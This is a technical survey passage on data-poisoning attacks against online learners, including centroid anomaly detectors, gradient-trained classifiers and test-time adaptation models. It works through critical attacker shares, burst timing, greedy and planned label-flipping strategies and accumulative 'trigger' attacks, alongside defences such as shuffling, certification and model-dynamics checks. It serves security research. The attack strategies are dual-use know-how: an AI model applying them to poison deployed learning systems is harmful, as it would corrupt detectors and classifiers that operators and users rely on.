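### The shares an attacker needs on real traffic

If an exploit lies D radii outside the ball, the attacker needs a ceiling of at least D. Solving D = ν/(1−ν) for ν gives his critical share:

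ν_crit = D/(1 + D)

Kloft and Laskov calculated the critical share for the same 20 exploit classes. They used each class's median distance from the edge of the ball and averaged over ten random sets of 1,000 benign requests. The shares ranged from 5.5 per cent for the ALT-N WebAdmin overflow to 15.2 per cent for an attack on the WebDAV component of Microsoft's IIS 5.0 server. The share was below 10 per cent for five classes and between 13.2 and 15.2 per cent for the other 15.

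These values leave out the effect of rejected benign points. With α = 0.005, the limit Kloft and Laskov chose, the full bound guarantees safety only up to shares of about 5.0 and 14.8 per cent for the same two exploits. The difference is small, but a defender who relies on the theorem should use the lower values.

Kloft and Laskov think that an attack could take too much traffic to be practical on highly visible sites, and that seems right for the largest ones. To reach the critical share, the attacker must send D attack points for every benign point. But on Kloft and Laskov's own server, the hardest of the 20 exploits would have taken about 2,600 requests a day, or one every 33 seconds, which a laptop could send.

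Hostile traffic in general is also far above these levels. Malicious bots produced 40 per cent of internet traffic in 2025, according to a report by the security company Thales, described in Help Net Security's *Bad bots make up 40% of internet traffic*. But that total combines many unrelated operators, few of whom can be trying to push a detector in the same direction, so a defender can't use it to estimate what share one attacker could get.

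Kloft and Laskov also simulated attacks on two of the exploits, using average-out and running each attack for ten times the window size. For the WebDAV exploit, which requires a displacement of about 0.18, they tried four shares:

| Attacker's share | Predicted ceiling | Reached 0.18? |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.053 | no |
| 10% | 0.111 | no |
| 14% | 0.163 | no |
| 16% | 0.190 | yes |

The predicted threshold of 15.2 per cent falls between the last two rows. For the ALT-N exploit, the predicted threshold was 5.5 per cent, and an attack with a 6 per cent share succeeded while one with 4.5 per cent failed. Kloft and Laskov call the bounds "surprisingly tight in practice".

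The results fit the theory well, but they don't establish that a share just below the threshold is safe. If the window in the attack that failed at 14 per cent held 1,000 points, as in a companion experiment, the settled displacement would have had a standard deviation of about 0.01, and the exploit would have been less than two standard deviations above the ceiling. The variance formula given earlier implies that the attacker should then get through after roughly 8,000 further arrivals, about as long as the whole experiment. Kloft and Laskov say that the system "can be considered safe" from the ALT-N attack at 4.5 per cent, but the expected wait there is only about 10,000 arrivals. An attacker aiming for the WebDAV exploit at 12 per cent, however, would have to wait for many millions. A defender with a window of this size needs to keep the attacker a few percentage points below the critical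 share.

Kloft and Laskov chose α = 0.005 based on the companion experiment. They mixed varying proportions of benign requests and attack points aimed at the WebDAV exploit, and recorded the highest false-positive rate over 10,000 arrivals and ten runs. They judged 0.005 high enough to avoid disrupting normal operation. But they measured the rate on 500 held-out requests, so it could change only in steps of 0.002, and the limit falls between two and three rejected requests. This value of α is reasonable for this dataset but probably shouldn't be copied to another one.

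### Drift, dependence and bursts

The simulations drew benign points at random, with replacement, from a pool of 500 requests. This guarantees a stable mean, independent points and no busy or quiet periods. The experiments therefore test the formulas only under the conditions they assume, which real traffic may not meet.

Consider a benign mean that moves by m radii towards the attacker's goal. Putting this into the recursion changes the ceiling to

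m + ν/(1−ν)

so legitimate drift adds directly to what the attacker can achieve. A drift of 0.05 radii would lower the critical share for the WebDAV exploit from 15.2 to about 11 per cent. For the ALT-N exploit it would fall from 5.5 per cent to less than 1. Drift in the opposite direction would help the defender by the same amount, but the attacker can choose his target and his moment. Where traffic changes with the time of day, he can attack at the hour when the benign mean lies closest to his exploit.

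Dependence between benign points does less harm. Visitors tend to send several similar requests in a row, which increases the fluctuations but leaves the expected displacement unchanged, because the recursion uses only the mean of the benign points. If benign requests arrived in groups of ten near-copies, their contribution to the variance would be roughly ten times larger, and an attacker waiting for a favorable fluctuation would get one sooner.

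The assumption of a steady share is much easier to violate. With a window of 1,000, an attacker can move the centre 0.18 radii by sending 180 points in a row. If he first waits for 3,420 benign points to arrive, his share of the whole stream is only 5 per cent. The ceiling for that share is 0.053 radii, less than a third of the distance he has moved the centre. The theorem is still correct, because random arrivals would practically never produce such a run, but a real attacker can choose when to send his points. Even on the web server in the experiment, which received about ten requests a minute, a simple script could send the whole burst between two visitors.

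Other kinds of network attack already come in short bursts. SiliconANGLE reports that nine in ten of the network-layer floods Cloudflare blocked in the first half of 2026 ended within ten minutes. Floods are meant to overload a server, not to retrain its detector, but they show that an attacker's share can be very high for a few minutes and close to zero for the rest of the day.

An attacker's share of requests can rise even if he doesn't change his behaviour. If he sends ten requests an hour around the clock, and benign visitors send 200 an hour by day and 20 by night, his share rises from about 5 per cent during the day to 33 per cent at night. With a small window, the detector could settle near the night-time ceiling of 0.5 before morning.

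*Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2020) studies neural networks that monitor a plant's sensors and retrain periodically on data that raised no alert. Their acceptance rule moves as they retrain, much like the centroid detector's. The attacker knows when to inject his samples so that the detector will use them for retraining, which the coin-toss model rules out.

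The ceiling offers little protection against such an attacker unless the defender limits the attacker's share within every stretch of about n arrivals, not only over a day or a week. Window size also determines how many points a single burst needs. Moving a window of 1,000 by 0.18 radii takes 180 points, while moving a window of 100,000 as far takes 18,000. However, the larger window also takes a hundred times as long to follow a legitimate change.

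## What happens on average to a learner trained by gradient steps?

The centroid detector confines every attack point to a ball. Most models trained by stochastic gradient descent impose no such limit, so an average-case analysis has to restrict the attacker in some other way. Margiotta and colleagues penalize the attacker for each change to a label, and work out where the model settles when the attacker balances that penalty against his goal.

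### One model teaches another

The method comes from statistical physics and uses two models, a teacher and a student. The teacher has fixed weights and produces the true label for every input. The student learns from the resulting stream by gradient steps. The inputs are random, typically Gaussian. Because the teacher's weights are known exactly, the error is a distance between the student's weights and the teacher's.

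The averaging works because every input is new. In *Optimal Protocols for Continual Learning via Statistical Physics and Control Theory* (2024), which applies the method to learning several tasks, this makes each input independent of the student's current weights, so you can average over the next input while holding the weights fixed. If the student saw the same data repeatedly, its weights would already depend on the next input, and this averaging would not be valid.

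The method also covers some nonlinear models. *A statistical physics framework for optimal learning* (Mignacco and Mori, 2025) applies it to two-layer networks. As the input dimension grows, the random fluctuations vanish, and a few overlaps between the student's and the teacher's weights follow ordinary differential equations.

To this pair Margiotta and colleagues add a third model, the target, which produces the labels that the attacker would like the student to give. These are the y* in his altered labels, (1 − a)y + a y*. In the linear version all three models simply multiply the input by their weights, and the student's average position lies on the line between the other two:

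student's weights = (1 − d) × true weights + d × target weights

So d = 0 means that the student has learned the truth, and d = 1 means that the attacker has got everything he wanted. At each step he pays

C a² + (1 − d)²

up to a constant factor. The first term is the price of changing labels, and the second is the student's remaining distance from the target. He tries to keep the long-run average of this sum as low as possible. The student has no acceptance rule and trains on whatever arrives.

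### Where the student settles

With very large batches, each batch looks like the last, so the attacker may as well use the same a every time. The student then fits the blended labels, and d = a. Minimising C a² + (1 − a)² gives

d = 1/(1 + C)

At C = 1, the student ends up halfway between the truth and the target. At C = 4 it moves a fifth of the way toward the target, and at C = 0.25 it moves four fifths of the way.

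The distance changes smoothly with C, but the student's accuracy may not. Suppose that the student sorts inputs into two classes by the sign of its output and the attacker wants every label reversed. The target's weights are then the true weights with a minus sign, and the formula for the student's weights becomes

student's weights = (1 − 2d) × true weights

At d = 0.49 the outputs are 2 per cent of their correct size but all have the right sign, while at d = 0.51 they all have the wrong sign. Since d passes 0.5 at C = 1, accuracy drops from 100 per cent to zero when C falls below 1. Margiotta and colleagues prove that this transition is discontinuous.

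A defender who monitors the size of the student's outputs would get plenty of warning before the student reaches the threshold, because the outputs shrink steadily towards zero as it approaches. Monitoring only accuracy would give no warning.

The jump depends on the attacker aiming for an exact reversal of the true weights. If the target's weights have the same length as the true ones but point 170 degrees away from them, accuracy falls steeply but continuously, from about 90 per cent at d = 0.4 to 16 per cent at d = 0.6. With a target at 90 degrees, accuracy falls only from 81 to 69 per cent over the same range.

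### Why single-point updates are the most exposed

When batches are small, the attacker can exploit the differences between them, because he sees each batch before choosing the value of *a*. The same *a* moves the student a long way on inputs where the true model and the target disagree strongly about the label, but has little effect where they give almost the same label.

Let s be the average squared disagreement in the current batch, divided by its long-run mean. For a small learning rate η, the batch changes d by ηs(a − d) on average. The attacker's gain from raising a is therefore proportional to (1 − d)s, and his marginal price is proportional to Ca. The greedy attack balances the two:

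a = (1 − d)s/C

An attacker who counted only the immediate gain would do less than this, because the gain from one step is tiny compared with its penalty. The greedy attacker here also plans only one step ahead, but gives that step extra weight to reflect how long its effect lasts.

The student settles when the average of s(a − d) is zero. Since s averages 1, this means d = E[sa] = (1 − d)E[s²]/C. For Gaussian inputs E[s²] = 1 + 2/P, where P is the batch size, and so

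d = 1/(1 + CP/(P + 2))

| Batch size P | d at C = 1 | Price below which reversed labels win |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.545 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 0.505 | 1.02 |
| Very large | 0.5 | 1 |

A learner that updates on single points is the most exposed because s varies most from one point to the next. In a batch of 100, uninformative points dilute the informative ones, so every batch is about equally useful to the attacker.

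The greedy attacker moves the student further than the constant attack does, with smaller changes on average. At C = 1 and P = 1, his average a is 0.25, half that of the constant attack, yet he moves the student to 0.75 rather than 0.5. He does this by making large changes to a few labels. More than half of his progress comes from the 5 per cent of points where a exceeds 1, meaning that he pushes the label past the target's own value.

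The greedy attack is also faster than the constant attack. If one clean point closes 1 per cent of the student's gap to the truth on average, the greedy attack on single points gets 95 per cent of the way to its steady state in about 75 points, while the constant attack takes about 300. Once the attacker stops, the student needs about 300 clean points to undo 95 per cent of the damage.

All this suggests that a developer could gain some safety by using larger batches. Unfortunately, this protection depends on the attacker having to use the same a for the whole batch. If he can choose a separately for each point, he sets it to (1 − d)z²/C, where z² is that point's own squared disagreement relative to the mean. The average of z⁴ is 3 for Gaussian inputs, so

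d = 1/(1 + C/3)

for every batch size. This is the single-point result again. An attacker who can edit labels at all can usually edit them one by one, so the rows for large batches in the table are probably too optimistic.

### When the attacker reaches only some of the points

If a share ν of each batch is open to the attacker and the rest is clean, Margiotta and colleagues' formula becomes

d = 1/(1 + CP/(νP + 2))

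The attacker again uses one value of a for each batch, and is penalized only for the labels he changes. With P = 10, ν = 0.2 and C = 1, he changes two of the ten labels in each batch, and d is 0.286, compared with 0.545 when he could change every label.

Unlike the centroid detector's ceiling of ν/(1 − ν), this value depends on the penalty on changes as well as the attacker's share. With no penalty, d reaches 1 for any share, because the formula lets a exceed 1. An attacker with a fifth of the labels can then push each one five times as far. The value of 0.286 also relies on a exceeding 1. If a were capped at 1 and the attacker did not choose which points he got, d could not exceed ν, which is 0.2 in this example. The cap matters much less when he reaches every point. At C = 1 and P = 1, it lowers d only from 0.75 to about 0.68.

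The formula also mixes clean and altered points inside each batch. A batch of one point is either clean or not, so the formula doesn't directly cover the learner that this whole subject began with, the one that updates on single points. Setting P = 1 and ν = 0.2 in it anyway gives 0.69, which is far too high. The calculation has to be repeated with each arriving point open to the attacker with probability ν, and it then gives

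d = 3ν/(3ν + C)

For ν = 0.2 and C = 1 this is 0.375, or about 0.18 if a cannot exceed 1. An attacker who controls a random fifth of the points therefore does more harm to a learner that updates on single points than an attacker who controls two points in every batch of ten does to a learner that updates on batches, at least when the attacker can overshoot.

The squared loss is partly to blame. Under it, the student's step is proportional to its error, so a wildly wrong label produces a wildly large step. Jeong, Needell and Rebrova (2024), in *Stochastic gradient descent for streaming linear and rectified linear systems*, study a single-point learner that minimises the absolute error instead. Its step depends only on the sign of the error:

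θ' = θ + η · sign(y − θ·x) · x

An attacker who alters a label can at most reverse the learner's step, however far he moves the label. If he can alter each point's label with probability ν, the expected movement towards the true model is proportional to 1 − 2ν, which is positive when ν is below one half. Jeong and colleagues prove that when the learning rate also shrinks exponentially, the learner recovers the true model for any ν below one half, with no limit on the size of the changes. No method could tolerate a larger share, because data with more than half of the labels' signs flipped would look exactly like data from the opposite model with less than half flipped.

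The guarantee requires many more points as the poisoned share ν nears the limit. The convergence rate contains a factor of (1 − 2ν)², so a share of 0.2 requires nearly three times as many points as clean data, and a share of 0.4 requires 25 times as many. Jeong and colleagues tested a share of 0.4 with 100-dimensional inputs, using both sign flips and large random errors, and the student still converged.

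However, the analysis is quite favorable to the learner because it assumes that the clean labels contain no noise and that the attacker cannot choose which points he gets. The shrinking learning rate is a bigger problem because, like infinite memory, it stops the learner from following legitimate change. With a constant rate, the learner would keep adapting, but its model would hover around the true one with an error that depends on the step size.

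### Does planning ahead help the attacker?

Margiotta and colleagues compare greedy and clairvoyant attacks with a constant attack, which uses the same value of a throughout, and a reinforcement-learning attack. The reinforcement-learning attack learns a policy for choosing a by trial and error, without needing a formula for how the student updates.

The greedy attacks were extremely efficient, especially with small batches. They performed nearly as well as the clairvoyant attacks, so reinforcement learning could improve on them only slightly.

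The steady-state formulas for the linear student show why. The long-run position is d = E[sa], and the attacker wants to make d as large as possible for a given average of a². The best way is to make a proportional to s, which the greedy rule already does. Knowing future batches adds almost nothing, because a student with a small learning rate averages over many of them. Seeing the current batch does help. At C = 1 on single points, the attacker's average cost is 0.5 with the best constant attack and 0.25 with the greedy one. With batches of ten, the greedy attack lowers it only to 0.45.

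This argument may not carry over to nonlinear students, where an early push can change how the student responds to later ones. Mignacco and Mori study a benign version of this problem, in which a trainer adjusts settings such as the learning rate or the difficulty of the examples to minimise the student's final error. They note that choosing the best adjustment at each step can greatly improve on a constant setting but doesn't in general give the best final result. An attacker could use the same methods to maximise the final error, and choosing the most damaging adjustment at each step would presumably not in general do the most damage by the end.

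### Tests on images, and a budget in place of a price

To test whether the results hold outside the linear theory, Margiotta and colleagues attacked image classifiers, some with much more complex architectures, on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR10 (small colour photographs). As before, accuracy collapsed when the attacker's penalty for changing labels fell far enough, and greedy attacks did the most harm when the data arrived in small batches. Pixels in real images are neither Gaussian nor independent, so this is decent evidence for the qualitative findings, though it doesn't show that d = 0.75 applies to any particular network.

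The parameter C is harder to use in practice. It measures how reluctant the attacker is to make large changes, and a defender has no obvious way to find that out. An attacker is more likely to face a hard limit, such as the number of accounts they control.

El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, use a limit of this kind instead of a penalty. Their attacker can alter a fraction k of each batch and flip a fraction b of those labels, so the overall share of flipped labels is ν = kb (ρ in their notation). The attacker cannot change the inputs. In softmax regression, which extends logistic regression to several classes, each label enters the gradient linearly. The attacker can therefore score every possible flip by how much it turns the update away from the honest direction, and make the highest-scoring flips until he reaches the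 limit. They prove that this greedy rule is optimal for a single step when the learner averages its gradients, but don't claim that it is optimal over a whole training run.

On MNIST and CIFAR10, the chosen label flips generally lowered accuracy more than the same number of random flips, and altering 5 per cent of the labels was enough to reduce accuracy or make training unstable. The rule also worked on a two-layer network, a case its derivation did not cover. But the learner went over its data for 200 epochs, and the attacker chose new flips each time, so the data were not quite a stream of fresh points.

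For the same overall share of flipped labels, the attacker usually did more harm by reaching many labels and flipping few of them (a larger k) than by reaching few and flipping them all (a larger b). El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi showed this most directly with a classifier for the digits 0 and 1.

The linear student shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that the attacker wants reversed labels, may flip 5 per cent of them overall, and always flips those where the true output is largest in size. For Gaussian inputs and the squared loss, the student settles at:

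| Share of labels he can reach (k) | Share of those he flips (b) | d |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 0.050 |
| 10% | 50% | 0.093 |
| 25% | 20% | 0.162 |
| 100% | 5% | 0.279 |

An attacker with access to every label needs to flip only about 12 per cent of them to push d past 0.5 and reverse the student completely. If he flipped labels at random, he would need to flip half. The greedy attack had the same advantage on single points, because both attackers concentrate on the inputs that move the student most. This difference is a reason to distrust any estimate of harm that depends only on the share of poisoned data.

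### Inputs with heavy tails, and poison without a direction

The factor of 3 in the single-point formulas is the average of z⁴ for a Gaussian variable. If extreme values are more common, the factor is larger. With a factor of 10, the single-point learner would settle at d = 10/11, or 0.91, for C = 1. In high dimensions the factor is often still close to 3, because z adds up contributions from many input features and such sums tend to be Gaussian. But if the target differs from the true model in only a few features, and those features have heavy tails, the Gaussian figure of 0.75 is too low.

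Heavy tails also change how harm grows with the attacker's share. In the single-point formula, d is roughly proportional to the share ν when ν is small. The student's extra squared error on clean data is proportional to d², so halving the share cuts the harm to about a quarter. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, prove that this quadratic law holds generally when the loss is smooth and the clean model sits at a well-defined minimum. They also construct a linear regression problem where it fails. The inputs have heavy tails, and the learner clips extreme values at a threshold that it adjusts to the amount of poison. A higher threshold keeps more of the rare clean examples but gives the poison more influence. At the best threshold, the extra error grows as a fractional power of the share.

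In one version of their problem, where the probability of exceeding a value u falls as 1/u³, the harm scales as the attacker's share to the power 4/3 if data are plentiful, but only to the power 3/5 if the number of parameters grows in proportion to the amount of data. With a power of 3/5, reducing the attacker's share a hundredfold would reduce the harm about 16-fold, compared with 10,000-fold under the quadratic law. These powers may not apply to an online learner, because their learner fits a fixed dataset rather than a stream, but they suggest that a small share of poison isn't necessarily harmless.

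The student never averages away the label attacks in the linear model because they all push it in a particular direction. Hu and Duan separate poison that shifts the average of the data from poison that only adds noise around it. They show in a special linear case that the noise's contribution to the error shrinks in proportion to 1/T after T batches, even if the attacker adds a limited amount of it to every batch. The student in that case gives each new batch less weight than the last. A student with a constant learning rate would keep some of the noise, but its estimates would still be centred on the true model.

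## How much must the attacker know about the data still to come?

When every point changes the model, the timing of an attack matters. Later updates can erase the effect of an early attack point. A late point has less time to do harm, and an attacker who prepares it in advance has to predict the model it will act on.

The running mean shows how much timing matters. With a constant learning rate of 0.01, each new point gets a weight of 0.01 in the mean, and every later update shrinks that weight by 1 per cent. After 300 more points, about 5 per cent of it is left. Suppose that an attacker may replace 40 points in a stream of 400, and that each attack point lies one unit from the benign mean in the direction of his goal. The learner's mean then moves this far on average:

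| Where the 40 attack points go | Distance moved at the end | Average distance over the whole stream |
|---|---|---|
| The first 40 positions | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Every tenth position | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| The last 40 positions | 0.33 | 0.02 |

An attacker who cares only about the final model should wait, while one who wants to do harm throughout should start at once. To time the attack well, the attacker has to know how quickly old points lose influence on the model and when the stream ends, but doesn't need to know any of the benign points.

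### An attacker who knows the whole stream

Wang and Chaudhuri study both goals with a clairvoyant attacker. In their semi-online setting only the final model counts, as when a developer trains a classifier on a stream and then puts it to use. In their fully online setting the harm counts at every step, as it would for a tool that keeps learning to predict stock prices. The attacker solves

maximise f(θ_T) (semi-online) or f(θ_1) + … + f(θ_T) (fully online)

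where f measures the harm done by a model with parameters θ. He may change at most K points, every point must stay inside a fixed region, and each θ must follow from the previous one by a gradient step. In the experiments, f was the fraction of inputs that the model misclassifies.

This fraction changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient for the attacker to follow. Wang and Chaudhuri replace it with a smooth loss. Maximising that loss directly can leave the attacker stuck at a classifier that gives every input the same label, so the attacker instead favours models that fit a set of examples with all the labels reversed. Changing one point affects every later model, so the attacker applies the chain rule backwards through the stream to compute the gradients for all the points in one pass.

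He still has to decide which points to change. There are about 10^55 ways to pick 40 positions out of 400, so Wang and Chaudhuri try three shortcuts:

- The Incremental attack repeatedly adjusts whichever point currently offers the largest gain.
- The Interval attack looks for the best run of K consecutive points.
- The Teach-and-Reinforce attack changes a block at the start and spaces the remaining changes evenly over the rest of the stream.

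They tested these on linear classifiers with streams of 400 points from four datasets: an artificial mixture of two Gaussians, handwritten 1s and 7s, pictures of sandals and boots, and spam email. The Incremental and Interval attacks were generally the most effective when only the final model counted, and Teach-and-Reinforce when the harm counted throughout. The first two attacks were free to choose their positions, and chose these:

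| Learning rate | Only the final model counts | Harm counts throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | end | start, sometimes spread out |
| Falls as 1/√t | end | start, sometimes spread out |
| Falls as 1/t | start | start |

The top row agrees with the running mean. In the bottom row, the last of the 400 steps is 1/400 the size of the first, so later points are too weak to undo an early change. The middle row is more surprising because the attacks targeted the end of the stream even though the first step is still 20 times as large as the last. The benign points in between must have reduced the effect of early changes by more than a factor of 20.

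Learners whose learning rate fell as 1/t were the most vulnerable, which Wang and Chaudhuri attribute to their heavy dependence on a few initial points. This complicates the earlier finding that infinite memory, which also gives each new point less weight, slows an attacker down. It does slow an attacker who arrives late, but one who is present from the beginning gets a lasting influence.

Taking order into account seems to help the attacker. The best of the three attacks did more harm than simple label flipping, and more than an attacker who ignored order and put his points at random positions. Wang and Chaudhuri show this in plots of accuracy and don't give a single figure for the gain. The comparison is also a bit unfair to the attacker who ignored order, because he used points designed to poison a model trained on a fixed dataset. Testing random positions with points tuned to the online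 learner would have isolated the value of order. Since the chosen positions mostly cluster at one end of the stream, an attacker could probably get much of the benefit from a rule of thumb, without seeing any future data.

### Planning against a simulated future

Zhang and colleagues drop the assumption of clairvoyance. Their attacker sees each benign point as it arrives and may replace it, but knows only the past. They treat his task as a control problem, the kind that engineers solve to keep a vehicle on course while conditions change:

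- The state is the current model θ_t together with the benign point z_t that has just arrived.
- The action is the point a_t that the attacker passes on to the learner instead.
- The cost is g = (size of the change from z_t to a_t) + λ × (how far the model is from what the attacker wants).

After each action, the learner updates its model and a new benign point arrives, which gives the next state. The attacker minimises the expected value of g_0 + γg_1 + γ²g_2 + …, where γ is slightly below 1, so later terms count for less.

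To compute that expectation exactly, the attacker would have to know the distribution of the benign data, so he substitutes the points he has already seen. At each step he draws an imaginary future of h points from them, works out the best sequence of changes for that future, and carries out only the first change. He plans again when the next real point arrives. Engineers call this model predictive control. Zhang and colleagues found that one imaginary future per step was enough. They also tried reinforcement learning, in which the attacker learns a policy once from 1,000 earlier points and then applies it without replanning.

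They prove a bound on what ignorance costs the attacker. If ε is the total difference between the true distribution and his estimate of it, and C_max is the largest possible cost of one step, he pays at most

γ C_max ε / (1 − γ)²

more than an attacker who knows the distribution. When the benign points come from a finite set, ε shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as he observes n of them.

The bound is extremely loose, though. The total cost can never exceed C_max/(1 − γ), so with γ = 0.99, the value in the experiments, the bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.01. Even for a stream that repeats just 100 distinct points, the formula requires about 1.4 million observations to guarantee anything with 95 per cent confidence. The theorem shows that the extra cost due to the attacker's ignorance eventually disappears, but experiments are needed to show whether it is small in practice.

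In their simplest experiment, the learner sorted numbers into two clusters and kept a centre for each. The benign numbers were scattered around −1 and +1, the centres started at −2 and +2, and the attacker wanted to push them out to −3 and +3. After 500 steps the total costs were:

| Attacker | Total cost |
|---|---|
| No attack | 3,643 |
| Greedy | 3,372 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,267 |
| Planning | 1,265 |
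| Clairvoyant | 1,256 |

The planner achieved 99.6 per cent of the clairvoyant attacker's savings without knowing any future point. Zhang and colleagues also ran ten tasks on real data, five with logistic regression and five with clustering. The planner matched the clairvoyant attacker on all seven tasks where it looked 80 steps ahead. On the other three, limited computing time restricted it to 20 steps, and it did worse than the reinforcement-learning policy.

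In all ten tasks, the greedy attacker did little better than no attack. A single point barely moves a model with a learning rate of 0.01, so an attacker who counts only the immediate effect has little reason to make a large change. The planner made large changes early. In four of the logistic regression tasks, this left it worse off than not attacking for roughly the first 50 steps, but afterwards small changes were enough to hold the model in place. The greedy attacks that Margiotta and colleagues found nearly as good as clairvoyant ones gave the next step extra weight, tuned on past data, to allow for its lasting effect. The attacker therefore seems to need mainly to know how long his changes will last, while knowing which benign points come next adds very little.

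This conclusion depends on future data resembling past data, as it did in the experiments. Zhang and colleagues drew every point at random, with replacement, from a fixed dataset, and gave the planner 1,000 earlier draws from the same dataset. With a dataset of a few hundred points, such as their Sonar data, the attacker would already have seen almost every point that could still arrive. If the benign data drifted, past points would predict future ones less well, and nobody in this line of work has measured how much this would weaken the attack.

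### Preparing the model for a sudden drop

An attack that lowers accuracy step by step gives the operator time to notice and stop it. *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that avoids this problem. The attacker first uses many updates to prepare the model while its accuracy stays roughly normal, then ruins that accuracy with a single batch, called the trigger.

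The principle follows from the gradient step. Let V be a set of held-out examples on which the operator measures performance. When the learner trains on a batch B with learning rate η, its loss on V changes by approximately

−η ∇ℓ(θ, V)·∇ℓ(θ, B)

Normally the two gradients point in broadly similar directions, because what the model learns from one batch also helps with other data, so their product is positive and the loss falls. During preparation, the attacker steers the model to a region where the product is strongly negative for the trigger batch, while keeping the loss on V close to its original value.

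Monitoring accuracy can therefore miss the attacker's preparation, because accuracy depends on the model's present outputs, while the coming damage depends on how the next update will change them. Two models with the same accuracy can change in opposite ways when trained on the same batch.

Pang and colleagues trained an image classifier on clean CIFAR10 pictures for 20,000 steps, reaching 83.38 per cent accuracy. After 1,000 steps of preparation by the attacker, accuracy was still 82.09 per cent, but one update on an unaltered batch then reduced it to 27.66 per cent. Without the preparation, a poisoned batch reduced it only to about 72 per cent.

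These numbers come from a simulation of federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model and send in updates instead of data, and the attacker altered the updates directly. In the simulation of online learning, the attacker could make only small changes to the pictures, and the drops were much smaller. With pixel changes of up to a tenth of the brightness range, a poisoned trigger on its own lowered accuracy from 83.38 to 80.52 per cent. After preparation, it lowered accuracy from 81.16 to 70.13 per cent. That drop is nearly four times as large, but the model still classified most pictures correctly. Some of the larger drops that Pang and colleagues report for online learning also required a change to the learner's momentum, a setting that someone who only supplies data can't change.

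The attacker does not need to alter every point. When the attacker could alter only a tenth of each batch, accuracy at the trigger still fell by about 6 percentage points. An attacker who alters every point during the preparation may still have altered only a small share of the whole stream. Pang and colleagues put this share at under 5 per cent in the 1,000-step attack, because it followed a long period of clean training. As with bursts against the centroid detector, an average over the whole stream hides how concentrated the attack was.

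Here the attacker must know the trigger's contents in advance, because he computes each preparatory batch from the live model and the trigger. An ordinary batch can serve as the trigger only if he can predict its exact contents, which seems unlikely on a public service. He can avoid this problem by supplying the trigger himself. He then has to control the data at one future moment, but he doesn't have to predict the benign data that arrive before it.

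An operator whose alarm goes off after accuracy drops can restore a saved copy of the model. But a copy saved during the preparation phase would have normal accuracy and still be vulnerable to the same trigger. The operator needs a copy saved before the preparation began, and the accuracy record may not show when that was.

A check that uses older versions of the model can do better. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery*, feed each incoming sample to both the current model and an old saved one and measure how much their outputs differ. Because the attacker tailors his samples to the current model, the outputs tend to differ more on poisoned samples than on clean ones. The saved version has to be old enough. For one type of network, using a version from 4 epochs (passes through the training data) earlier gave difference scores of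 0.33 for poisoned samples and 0.52 for clean ones. Using a version from 36 epochs earlier gave scores of 14.5 and 5.7.

Zhu and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about this check and tries to keep the disagreement small. As they strengthened that constraint, the drop at the trigger shrank from 30 points to about 5. Their results also suggest that the preparation may be noticeable. In their main test without a defence, accuracy had already fallen from 86.3 to 75.7 per cent before the trigger reduced it to 50.4. Many operators would have noticed the first fall, but it took only one preparatory batch, so they would have had little time to react.

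### What a defender gains from secrecy

Hiding the stream protects a learner very little if the data are stable, because past points served the attacker who planned ahead almost as well as future ones. Some attackers need neither past nor future data. *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues, 2025) studies a model that learns groups of image classes one after another and keeps no old images. The attacker sees one group of data, has no access to the model, knows nothing about the other groups, and only applies a standard distortion, such as blur.

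In one test, the learner trained on the ten CIFAR10 classes in five successive pairs, and the attacker distorted every picture of one class in the third pair. This lowered final accuracy from 62.3 to 43.8 per cent on the earlier classes and from 63.9 to 50.2 per cent on the later ones. When the model trained on all ten classes together, the same distortion did not harm the other classes. Accuracy on the current pair barely revealed the attack, because the operator takes the validation pictures from the same poisoned data. But the attacker needs a lot of control over the group he poisons. In tests on CIFAR100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, distorting 80 per cent of the pictures in the chosen classes did much less harm than distorting all of them.

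Secrecy about the model protects the learner more, though a determined attacker can get around part of it. *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines image classifiers that keep adapting to the unlabelled pictures that users send. It assumes that the attacker knows the model's original weights, which are often public, but can't see the current weights or other users' pictures. The attacker queries the live model, trains a copy to imitate its answers, and uses the copy to design the poison. This worked about as well as having the live weights. Even so, Su and colleagues found these systems more robust than earlier studies had suggested, partly because those studies gave attackers access that real ones would lack. Keeping the original weights private too would presumably make the copy harder to build, but the paper assumes that the attacker has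 them.

The update schedule may be the most useful thing to hide, at least when a developer trains on a stream and then freezes the model. In the running-mean example, an attacker who knows the freezing date puts his 40 points at the end and moves the mean by 0.33. If he doesn't know the date and spreads the points evenly, he moves it by 0.10. Keeping the date secret would prevent about 70 per cent of the damage, which is far more than the planner lost by not knowing the future data.

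An attack can still do harm when the data to come is kept secret from the attacker. *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (2023) considers an attacker who cannot choose where in the stream his samples land. A small share of poisoned samples, scattered at random, degraded the models significantly. In another test, clean samples that arrived after the attack brought a model back only to 64.47 per cent.

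A learner in continuous use has no freezing date for the operator to hide. The attacker can send his 40 points in a row and exploit the result immediately, before benign data dilute their effect. An operator could take away his control over the order by holding incoming points for a while and shuffling them before training. In the running-mean example, shuffling all 400 points would limit even an attacker who knows everything except the shuffled order to about 0.10 on average. However, holding the points would delay the learner's response to legitimate change by the same amount of time.

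## What can be guaranteed against an attacker who adapts to the learner?

A certificate is a computed upper bound on the harm that any attack within stated rules can do, even if the attacker watches the model and reacts to every change in it. Secrecy and shuffling make attacks harder, but they don't give the operator such a bound. A different kind of guarantee covers learners that may decline to answer. It holds however much of the stream the attacker controls, but only if every label is correct.

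### A bound that holds for every strategy

Bose and colleagues give what they believe is the first general method for certifying a learner against adaptive poisoning. As in the limited-control model, attack points arrive at random with probability ν. The attacker can watch the model and react, choosing each attack point from a fixed permitted set, such as all points within some distance of the benign mean. The attacker tries to maximize the long-run average of a loss ℓ(θ).

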